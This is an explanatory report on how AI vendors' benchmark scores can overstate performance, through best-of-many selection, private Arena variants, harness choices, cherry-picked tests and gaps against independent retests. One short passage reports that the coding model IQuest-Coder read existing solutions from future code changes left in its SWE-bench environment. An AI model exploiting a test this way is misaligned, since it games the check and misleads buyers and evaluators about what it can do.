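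Schneider and colleagues reanalyzed seven large collections of tuning runs, leaving out runs in which tuning had barely helped. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of the gain from tuning. But in about 10% of runs, the final choice was worse than the setting the program started with. More data and more thorough validation reduced the problem.

One of their results shows that disappointment can increase while selection loss falls. Some programs draw a new validation set for every try, so that no setting keeps benefiting from one lucky set. The researchers tested this in runs with a single validation set per try, scoring models by how well they ranked positive cases above negative ones. On a 100-point scale, redrawing inflated the winner's score by about 5.5 points more but reduced the loss of true quality by about 0.6 points.

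The tuning studies do not necessarily contradict the Kaggle results. Many of the Kaggle tests had thousands of public items, and people decided what to submit. The tuning programs usually had 500 examples and used every score they got.

### Searching for the best prompt

Developers of language models now run similar searches over prompts, worked examples and the programs that call the model. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulated two equally good systems on the same 500 questions. Each developer tried several equally good configurations and reported the best score. When both tried three, their scores were about 1.5 points too high, and each system won about half the time. When one developer tried 50 and the other tried three, the first developer's score was 4.0 points too high and its system won 94% of the time. The extra 2.5 points are vendor-specific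 overstatement, caused entirely by trying more configurations.

The paper proposes a reporting method called SIREN, which keeps the choice of a configuration separate from its scoring:

1. Finish the search and freeze a shortlist of configurations.
2. Take questions that the search never used and split them randomly into two halves.
3. Score the shortlist on one half, and give each configuration a weight that rises with its score.
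4. Use those weights to average the configurations' scores on the other half.
5. Repeat with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

Within each split, no question then affects both the weights and the score. A statistical procedure also estimates the margin of error, including the part due to the choice of weights.

The experiment covered 11 open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, with two search methods and four search budgets, for a total of 176 combinations. When the best configuration's score was reported, as is usual, it was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's estimates were within about 0.2 points of the reference value.

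That comparison makes the usual practice look worse than it is. It uses the quality of SIREN's own weighted mixture as the reference, and the weights are nearly equal. A configuration that scores 40% gets only about 10% more weight than one that scores 30%. Much of the gap may therefore be a real difference between the best configuration and the average one. When the researchers judged each method by the quality of what it would actually select, the usual practice overestimated that quality by only 0.22 points on average. By this standard, it was also as accurate as SIREN in determining whether tuning had beaten the untuned default, with both correct in 165 of 176 cases.

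The 0.22 figure is probably too low. The simulation redrew from the existing questions and treated each configuration's score on them as its true quality, so it missed any luck already in those scores. As long as the top configuration is at least as good as the average one, the true inflation should be no more than about 1.9 points, the average gap in the original comparison. The searches ran on separate questions, and only the final choice used the questions that produced the score, so a vendor that searches on the benchmark itself could gain more than either figure.

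### Do contest results apply to vendors?

The Kaggle results are reassuring about contests, but vendors have different incentives. A Kaggle entrant who overfits to the public score gains nothing, because the private score decides the prize. The team that led the Higgs contest lost its place when the private scores came out. A vendor in the same position would have kept its lead, because its published score attracts buyers and often there is no private score to correct it.

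Kaggle also limits how often entrants can submit. A vendor that has a benchmark's questions and answers can run it as often as its budget allows, and can let software decide what to try next. The tuning studies are therefore closer to a vendor's situation than the contests are, although the models in those studies were much simpler.

Even a private test can become less reliable with repeated use. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organizers of an earlier ARC Prize test had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, and they acknowledged a risk of overfitting. If the tasks had been yes-or-no questions and one player had received all the scores, the majority vote could have recovered nearly every answer. The real risk was much smaller because the tasks had many possible answers and the scores went to many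 teams.

Inflation grows slowly with the number of versions tried if the vendor only picks the best one. In the earlier example, where versions of a model differ on 50 of 500 questions, trying 10,000 versions instead of 100 raises the inflation from about 1.8 to 2.7 points. If the versions were completely unlike each other, it would rise from 5.6 to 8.6. A vendor that tries a hundred times as many versions as its rival would thus gain about 1 to 3 points from luck alone, which is more than the gaps between the leading models in OpenAI's DeepSWE comparison. The vendor could gain more by using each score to improve the next version, or by publishing only the best of several private versions, as vendors have done on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena.

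## How much can a vendor gain by choosing which results to report?

A vendor can overstate its system's performance without publishing false numbers. It can test several variants of a model and publish the best result, run one test in several set-ups and report the most favorable result, or run many tests and advertise only the ones that went well. The gain depends on how many options the vendor tried and how much the results varied, and whether the choice misleads a buyer depends on why they varied.

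### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. If one model is rated 100 points above another, voters should prefer it about 64% of the time. Vendors can also test unreleased models under code names and see the results privately. The leaderboard lists only the models they release.

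*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined how vendors privately tested variants of their models on a leaderboard before choosing which results to publish. The team relied partly on data and models from Cohere, a vendor that competes on the same leaderboard. Between January and March 2025, the team collected 5,864 head-to-head contests between models and asked the unnamed models who had trained them. It found 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 launch, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon and 1 from Reka. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Models don't always identify their makers correctly, and other vendors may have tested more variants before their launches.

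Publishing only the best of several results creates a winner's curse within a single company. For evenly matched models, a rating based on n votes has a standard error of about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. The best of 27 independent ratings is too high by 2.0 standard errors on average (see the earlier table of expected maximums). A vendor that entered the same model 27 times, with 3,000 votes each time, and published only the best rating would gain about 13 points from luck.

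Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real leaderboard. They submitted two copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the organizers that they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the copies scored 1069, with a margin of error of 27 points, and 1054, with a margin of about 20, and argued that the difference was ordinary noise. That is right, since a gap of 15 to 17 points is about one standard error if those are 95% margins. But a vendor that published the 1069 and withdrew the other copy would have gained from that noise. The margins also imply only about 600 to 1,200 votes per copy, so luck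 mattered more in this experiment than it would with 3,000 votes.

### A better variant or a luckier one?

The two sides disagreed most about a simulation. The main text of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but an appendix reports a gain of 50 points from 20 variants for the same simulation. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical reply, quotes the claim as 100 points from 20 variants. The gain is proportional to how widely the simulated variants' scores differ, and the paper's two results imply standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points. Neither result comes from Arena data, so neither shows how much vendors actually gained.

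The operators simulated 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each and found a gain of about 11 points. The formula in the appendix of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 17.7 points for the same case, but it uses an approximation that overestimates the gain. The exact expected maximum is 14.3 points. The two sides therefore nearly agree on how much a vendor can gain from luck alone.

The rest of the dispute is about variants that really differ. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counts the whole gain as bias. The operators object that this mixes luck with a real improvement, and that helping vendors find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. The variance split from the earlier section on overstatement separates the two. If the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of σv and the noise has a standard deviation of σe, then:

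**gain from luck = expected maximum × σe² / √(σv² + σe²)**

Replacing σe² in the numerator with σv² gives the gain from picking a better variant. For 27 variants, the gains over an average variant are:

| True spread of variants (σv) | Votes per variant | Total gain | From a better variant | From luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 12.7 | 0 | 12.7 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 23.7 | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 3,000 | 41.9 | 38.1 | 3.8 |
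| 0 | 1,000 | 22.0 | 0 | 22.0 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 29.7 | 13.5 | 16.2 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 45.6 | 35.0 | 10.6 |

When the variants differ more, the vendor gains more in total and a smaller share of that gain comes from luck. The operators are therefore right that a large gain from private testing must come mostly from real differences between variants, at least when each variant has thousands of votes.

However, "better" here means that Arena's voters like a variant more, and a buyer may need something else. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model on different mixtures of data. The version trained with no Arena data beat a rival from Meta in 23.5% of comparisons on 500 requests taken from Arena, and the version trained with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, were 66.5% and 65.9%. LMArena points out that an AI judge decided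 the comparisons, so the experiment can't show how far Arena ratings would rise. It does show that variants can differ greatly on one kind of task and hardly at all on another. A vendor that picks the variant Arena's voters like best may therefore increase its vendor-specific overstatement, b, for a buyer with other work to do, and more votes would not remove that increase.

### Llama 4 and the rules that followed

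Meta went further by entering a variant that it didn't release. In April 2025 this "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users soon noticed that the released version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers seen in the contests. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that the model was customized to please human voters. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted the company had "fudged" the results.

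Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now requires a vendor that releases a model early on the platform to confirm in writing that the public release will be identical. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested. Any model that a vendor first tested in private has a "preliminary" rating until it receives enough new votes after its release.

Fresh votes reduce the gain from luck, but the size of the reduction depends on whether Arena adds them to the old votes or counts them alone, which the policy does not specify. In the example of 27 identical variants, adding 2,000 fresh votes to 3,000 old ones would leave about 8 of the 13 points gained by luck, while counting only the fresh votes would leave none.

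Singh and colleagues had asked for a strict public limit on how many variants a vendor can test privately, and for permanent publication of every variant's score. Arena still lets vendors test several variants, subject to its capacity, and withdraw them. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records no limit between late April and late October 2026.

### Choosing the set-up

A vendor with only one model can still choose how to run the test. OpenAI published its launch page for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon with different figures. Forlini compared archived copies of the page. The table shows some of the changes, with the last column updated using a later version of OpenAI's page.

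| Test and model | First version | After republication | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2 | 2 | 4.2 |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2 | 9.4 | 12.2 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Astra | 97.6 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8 | 78 | 83, then 87.8 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83 | 80.5 | 83 |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6 | 58.1 | 58.1 |

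OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. It said the changes were fixes meant to give the best estimate of how the available models perform. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the late changes because such details are often still shifting just before a launch. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more suspicious. They noted that a company can rerun tests under different conditions very quickly, and that OpenAI's technical documentation did not give the number of items in its hallucination test.

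The revisions show how much a vendor's choices can change a comparison. Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, went from 9.8 points to 19.6, then to 14.6 and back to 9.8, while Astra's own score never changed. The FrontierMath scores in the table are all consistent with a test of 41 problems. If the test was that size, the swing of almost 10 points came from four problems. The revisions don't show a consistent attempt to favor Astra, since some helped Anthropic's models and OpenAI reversed several that had helped its own.

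Luck can also raise the reported score when a vendor reports the highest score across effort settings, as OpenAI does. A draft that the company sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while the published page gives 99.9%. In the harness that preserves the model's reasoning, ARC Prize got 98.6% at the maximum setting and 99.9% two settings lower. The six settings averaged 98.3%. Since more effort should not normally make a model worse, the 1.3-point difference is probably mostly luck.

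The choice of harness mattered far more, since Astra scored only 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness. OpenAI has a reasonable case for the higher figure. In July 2026 it explained that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when a conversation grew too long. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product, Codex, instead keep the reasoning and summarize long conversations. On the benchmark's public games, those two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it generated to a sixth of the previous amount.

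The comparison with other models is harder to defend. OpenAI's launch table lists Astra at 99.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% in the same row. According to a footnote, Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness, but Sol's score came from the standard one. In the standard harness, Astra's lead over Sol would be about 55 points instead of 92. If Opus 5 also ran in the standard harness, as the lack of a footnote suggests, Astra's lead over it would shrink from about 70 points to 32.5, so more than half of the apparent lead would come from the harness.

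Anthropic adjusts tests too. According to OpenAI's footnotes, the results in Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5.1 used modified tasks and grading on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and three modifications to a design test called BenchCAD. OpenAI reported Claude's OSWorld scores under the official settings but its BenchCAD scores with Anthropic's modifications. A buyer has to read the notes for each figure to know whether two figures in the same row are comparable.

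### Choosing the tests

The vendor also decides which tests to show. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 major AI developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Of these, 63.2%, or about 146, were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. A few were widely used, including GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Different developers also presented the same benchmark as evidence of different abilities.

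When two vendors report different tests, the common shift no longer cancels. If the tests flatter systems by c₁ and c₂ points, the subtraction from the first section becomes:

**difference in reported scores = difference in q + difference in b + difference in e + (c₁ − c₂)**

The last term can be larger than all the others combined. Top scores on SWE-Bench Pro were at first far below those on SWE-bench Verified, so if one vendor reports 60% on Verified and another reports 40% on Pro, a buyer can tell little about which system is better. The buyer would need a third party to run both systems on the same test.

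Selective reporting can mislead buyers even when vendors include their rivals' scores. Suppose two systems are equally good overall, but the gap between their scores varies from test to test with a standard deviation of 3 points. Both vendors run the same ten tests, and each advertises the three on which it did best against the other. Each can truthfully show an average lead of about 3.2 points. The two advertisements will have no test in common, because the first vendor's three best results are the second vendor's three worst.

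Selective reporting may explain only part of what Baack and colleagues found. Developers also build new tests when old ones become too easy, and a model that generates images needs different tests from one that writes code. The percentages count each benchmark once, no matter how often developers used it, so a buyer comparing two large language models may still find several shared tests.

OpenAI's launch tables for Astra have 40 rows, and 13 of them include no score for any competitor's model. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash has a score in only eight. Some of those gaps exist because OpenAI built the tests itself, and a blank does not show that a rival would have done badly. But a buyer who uses these tables to choose between Astra and Gemini has to rely on eight tests that OpenAI picked.

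### Why unequal freedom matters more

If every vendor reports the best of the same number of equally noisy results, every score rises by about the same amount on average, which does little to change which system a buyer chooses. A vendor gains an advantage when it can pick from more results than its competitors.

A simple rule gives the size of the advantage. Suppose two systems are equally good, one vendor publishes the best of N independent results, and the other the best of M. Each of the N + M results is equally likely to be the highest, so the first vendor comes out ahead with this probability:

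**N / (N + M)**

If two vendors' systems are equally good, a vendor that reports the best of 27 tries has a 27/28, or 96%, chance of outscoring one that reports a single try. The same calculation gives 50/53, or 94%, for 50 tries against three, which matches the simulation of prompt searches in the previous section.

Choosing from many results can also put a worse system ahead. In the next table, one vendor's model is really 10 Arena points worse than its rival's. Each vendor enters identical copies of its model, and each copy gets 3,000 votes.

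| Copies of the worse model | Copies of the better model | Chance that the worse model ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 13% |
| 27 | 27 | 1.5% |
| 27 | 1 | 64% |

If the vendor of the worse model enters 27 copies and the other vendor enters one, the worse model usually wins. When both enter 27, the ranking is more reliable than when each enters one, because the best of 27 results varies less than a single result. Averaging each vendor's 27 results would make the ranking even more reliable.

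Singh and colleagues disagree with LMArena about whether vendors had equal freedom to test variants on Arena. They found no private variants from academic labs and suspected that only some vendors knew about the option. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any vendor could test as many variants as the platform had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. Both accounts could be true, because a vendor benefits from a public policy only if it knows about the policy and has variants to test.

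Vendors that follow the same rules can still have different budgets. ARC Prize's 12 runs of Astra, at six effort settings in two harnesses, cost about $359,000 in total. A large vendor can afford to try that many options before publishing a figure, but a small one may have to publish its first result.

Vendors that make the same number of tries can still gain different amounts. A vendor whose variants differ more will gain more from choosing among them, and a change of harness can help one model more than another. So when vendors select equally, much of the inflation is common to all their results, but some of it still differs between them.

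Singh and colleagues also wanted vendors to disclose how many variants they had tested. With that number, a buyer could at least put an upper limit on the part of a vendor's gain that is due to luck. At 3,000 votes per variant, that part would average no more than about 13 points for a vendor that tested 27 variants, and zero for a vendor that tested one.

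## How far are vendors' figures from independent measurements?

If a vendor publishes its luckiest run or tests in a generous harness, an independent tester who runs the same model should usually get a lower score. Comparing the two figures gives some idea of how much vendors overstate and how much that varies between them. But an independent figure can also be lower because the tester used a different set-up or different tasks, so it helps to split the difference:

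**vendor's figure − result on the buyer's own work = rerun gap + set-up gap + task gap**

- The *rerun gap* is the drop when someone else repeats the same test in the vendor's own set-up. Lucky runs, selective reporting and mistakes all cause it.
- The *set-up gap* is the further drop when the tester switches to the harness and computing budget that the buyer will have.
- The *task gap* is the further drop when the buyer's own tasks replace the test's. It includes the effect of memorized answers and of luck in which tasks the test contains, because neither shows up until the tasks change.

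Each gap can include both common shift and vendor-specific overstatement.

### Seven developers' scores on a science test

Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared its own results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, with the published figures.

| Model | Published score | Independent score | Difference | Standard error of independent score |
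|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

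Mistral had not published a score, so the last row uses another tester's figure that the company endorsed. The other seven developers reported scores that were on average 1.1 points above the independent ones. Their models ranked in the same order in both columns, with Grok 4 first. On this test, a buyer who picked Grok 4 would have had a disappointment of 0.5 points and no selection loss.

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. But its method could have caught only large overstatements. For a model with a standard error of 2.7 points, it flags differences above 5.3 points, so it would usually miss a 3-point overstatement.

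The standard errors are also too large for this purpose. They mostly reflect chance in which questions GPQA Diamond contains, which affects both figures similarly because the developers and Epoch AI used the same questions. This probably explains why the seven differences have a standard deviation of only 1.0 point, when independent errors of the stated size would have produced one of nearly 3. The average excess is 1.1 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 when calculated from the observed spread. The developers' figures were therefore probably slightly too high, though seven models is a small sample.

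An overstatement that varies by 1 point matters little here, because the models' independent scores vary by about 8 points. It would account for less than 2% of the winner's lead under the variance split in the earlier section on overstatement. It matters more for a buyer choosing among the top three models, whose published scores are within 1.8 points of each other.

These scores provide almost no evidence about whether weaker vendors overstate more. The correlation between a model's independent score and its developer's excess is about −0.2, but with seven models the true value could be anywhere from −0.8 to +0.7.

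The most important limit is that a retest with the same questions cannot detect memorized answers, because a model that has seen the questions will do just as well for the independent tester. The close agreement shows that the rerun and set-up gaps were small on GPQA Diamond, but it does not measure the task gap.

### A larger comparison with messier data

*Close, But How Close?* (2026), a project from the SPAR research fellowship program, compares 194 pairs of scores on 15 benchmarks, each pairing a developer's figure with an outsider's for the same model on the same test, with data up to March 2026. The developers' figures were 5.0 points higher on average, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 6.6. If the pairs are independent, this interval implies that the gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points, ten times the spread on GPQA Diamond.

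These numbers deserve little weight. Language models matched the names of models and benchmarks across three databases, and a wrong match, such as pairing a developer's score for a high-effort version with an outsider's score for the standard one, would look like overstatement. According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, an audit found 27 problems with the method, including a bias toward versions of models that reason at length. It also describes a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the average, which contradicts the figure of 5.0. The project found no significant difference between US and Chinese developers, but it gives the p-value for that comparison as 0.29 in one place and as 0.13 in *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026).

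LLM Stats' *Coding claims vs hard evidence* makes a rougher comparison, between the combined coding scores that developers reported for 49 models and a mixture of verified benchmarks and users' votes. The correlation is 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 between reported score and quality in the five-vendor example, but this is mostly a coincidence, since the votes and verified tests are themselves noisy and may measure different skills.

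Independent testers also make errors, which can make a vendor's figure look overstated. Epoch AI found that changing the harness altered scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. When it ran several open models through different hosting companies, some hosts returned errors or cut answers short, which lowered the scores, and they handled a newer model worse than an established one. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service test between two ways of connecting to its model, so an outside tester who picks the wrong one could publish a score far below what a careful buyer would get. Even on GPQA Diamond, the two outside testers of Mistral's model differed by 2.7 points, which is larger than the gap between Epoch AI's figure and the developer's own for six of the seven developers.

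Vendors can make mistakes in their own favor, too. IQuest-Coder, a fairly small coding model, scored higher than much larger competitors on SWE-bench. A developer then noticed that the test environment contained the projects' future code changes, and The Decoder reports that the model had been reading existing solutions from them.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known large gap is on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model could solve over 25% of them, when no model on the market could solve more than 2%. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and Epoch AI, which created the test, measured its score at about 10%.

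OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had attributed the first figure to "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model did a lot of computing for each answer. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* describes that figure as a likely upper bound, from a version that used more computing than the one on sale. Epoch AI suggested two other possible causes. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, and it may have tested the model on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used an updated set of 290. The two totals don't show how much each cause contributed. For a buyer who could only get the released version, most of the 15 points would have been disappointment, whatever the cause.

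The gap was even larger for o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems when it could run Python code, but it solved 11% in Epoch AI's harness.

Yet these gaps would hardly have misled anyone about which vendor to choose. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse) lists results in which OpenAI's models took the first four places, ahead of xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude. A buyer who chose OpenAI because of the December announcement had therefore picked the leading vendor on this test. But OpenAI's cheaper o4-mini scored higher than o3, at between 15% and 19%, so choosing o3 meant a selection loss of 5 to 9 points.

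Epoch AI was not fully independent of OpenAI, which commissioned FrontierMath and owns its problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that the institute needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and that many contributors to the test did not know about it. This relationship would be more likely to bias Epoch AI's result in OpenAI's favor than against it, so it makes the low figure more credible.

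### Scores that hold up on one test and not on others

In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. CAISI (2026) first reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, to rule out errors in its own set-up. It then ran the model on nine benchmarks it had chosen in advance, two of which were not public.

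On the tests DeepSeek chose, its model was about as capable as US models from two months earlier, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On CAISI's suite, it performed like OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. Using a statistical model, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's model had about a third of Opus 4.6's odds of solving a given task.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) did the same for another downloadable Chinese model, which its developer had ranked between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI again reproduced the developer's scores, this time on two public tests. It agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest downloadable model for coding, but the model scored well below even the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test. The table shows CAISI's own measurements for both models on part of the suite.

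| Test | Public? | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 91 | 90 | 91 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 92 | 97 | 99 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Yes | 79 | 74 | 75 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 46 | 32 | 39 |
| PortBench (translating programs) | No | 60 | 44 | 42 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | No | 63 | 46 | not reported |

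A buyer who looked only at the first two rows could have picked either Chinese model over Opus 4.6 and ended up with a model that scored 16 to 18 points lower on work like PortBench. Checking the developers' science scores would not have prevented this, because those scores were accurate.

Memorized answers or heavy tuning to popular tests could produce this pattern, but so could a real difference in skills. The tests in the last three rows require long sequences of actions or unfamiliar kinds of reasoning, and a model may be better at exam questions. Both models also trail on the hacking puzzles, even though those are public. CAISI's harness may suit some models better than others, and CAISI notes that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers'. Even in mathematics, GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI also belongs to a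 government that competes with China in AI, though it finalized the DeepSeek suite before seeing the results.

The two models matched a stronger rival on popular tests but trailed it on others. If overstatement explains part of this pattern, the pattern supports the case in which weaker vendors overstate more, but two models from one country are weak evidence.

### How often can anyone check?

A buyer can seldom compare a vendor's figure with an independent one, because usually only one party has reported results for a given model on a given benchmark. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Of 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party. That party was often an outside leaderboard rather than the developer, so 98.2% is not the share of vendor figures that lack an independent check.

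Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which different organizations had reported the same measurement. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. The study did not allow for sampling noise, which alone could exceed that threshold on a small test, and the 94 include cases where the developer reported the lower score.

Developers also leave out details that an outsider would need to repeat their tests. In 180 cases with figures from both a developer and an outsider, the developers reported none of the basic settings, such as the limit on answer length, and the outsiders reported about 17% of them. Without those settings, a tester who gets a lower score can't tell whether the difference comes from rerunning the test or from setting it up differently.

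The technical reports that accompany new models rarely include independent measurements. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined a random sample of 40 reports on downloadable models and found that only eight included any third-party evaluation. In their comparisons with rivals, 22 reports took some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports. Developers had rerun the rivals' models in one set-up for only eight reports. Language models classified the reports and no human has checked the results, although two models working separately mostly agreed on these items. Outsiders may also have tested some of the models after the reports came out.

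### Finished products: sepsis alerts and legal research

Buyers of finished products have even less independent evidence, because outsiders can't download most of these products to test them. Some of the published gaps are also much larger. One of the best documented involves a program from Epic, a large US supplier of hospital record systems. Hundreds of hospitals used the program to warn staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

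In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction program on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They mainly measured how often the program gave a higher risk score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Guessing would achieve 50%. Epic reported 76% to 83% in its documentation, but the researchers found 63%.

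The program raised an alert in 6,971 of the stays and caught 843 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, so staff received about eight alerts for each case it caught. It missed the other 1,709 cases. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics.

Much of the gap depends on which risk scores are counted. The 63% counts only scores from before the sepsis began. When the researchers included scores from the next three hours, the result rose to 80%, within Epic's range. By then, doctors have often noticed that the patient is ill and begun to act, which makes the prediction easier and less useful. Epic may therefore have fairly measured something that hospitals did not need. The study gives strong evidence of how far the program fell short of expectations, but it did not test a rival program, so it cannot show whether the hospitals should have bought from someone else.

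Tests of legal research tools compare rival products. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters had said that its tools avoided invented answers by relying on its own trusted legal content. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale asked the companies' products just over 200 questions. They fixed the questions in advance and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it.

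Lexis+ AI hallucinated in 17% of its answers and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, in 33%. GPT-4, a general model without access to a legal database, did so in 43%. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and completely, and Westlaw's tool 42%. A law firm that treated the two companies' assurances as equally good, and chose Westlaw for some other reason, would have had about twice as many hallucinated answers as with Lexis+ AI. The difference between the two tools' hallucination rates is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

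Both vendors could dispute how large their overstatement was. Read literally, LexisNexis's promise covered only links to real documents, and an answer can link to a real case and still misdescribe it. Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the kinds of questions its customers ask. Some of the Stanford questions were deliberately hard and included false assumptions that a good tool should correct. Easier questions would probably have raised both tools' scores, but the difficulty of the questions would not explain why one tool did so much worse than the other.

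### An AI detector and Ontario's medical scribes

A vendor can turn an accurate figure into a false one by applying it too widely. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed it was over 98% accurate "across all types of text" from AI programs such as ChatGPT (Federal Register, 2025). The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the tool was just 53% accurate on general-purpose text, close to a coin toss. Truth in Advertising (2025) quotes the agency's explanation that the underlying model was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles, and that Workado never checked whether it worked as well on the marketing text its customers typically submitted.

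Workado settled, and the FTC's final order forbids it to make claims about such products without reliable evidence. The tool may well have been 98% accurate on academic abstracts, in which case nearly all of the 45-point difference is a task gap. A retest on abstracts would show whether it was. The claim was an overstatement because Workado promised that the figure held for every kind of text.

In May 2026, Ontario's auditor general reported on the 20 vendors of AI scribes that the provincial government had approved. AI scribes listen to a doctor's conversation with a patient and write the medical notes. Government staff had played each scribe two simulated consultations. According to *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*, all 20 made at least one error. Nine invented information about the patient, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed key details.

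These results come without published accuracy figures from the vendors, so they can't show how much any vendor overstated, but they do show what can happen when a buyer hardly checks. Doctors writing in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* (2026) considered the agency's reliance on vendors' unverified information the audit's most significant finding. The accuracy of the notes counted for only 4% of a vendor's score, while a presence in Ontario counted for up to 30%, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reports that 11 of the 20 vendors had not supplied the required outside security reports or certification.

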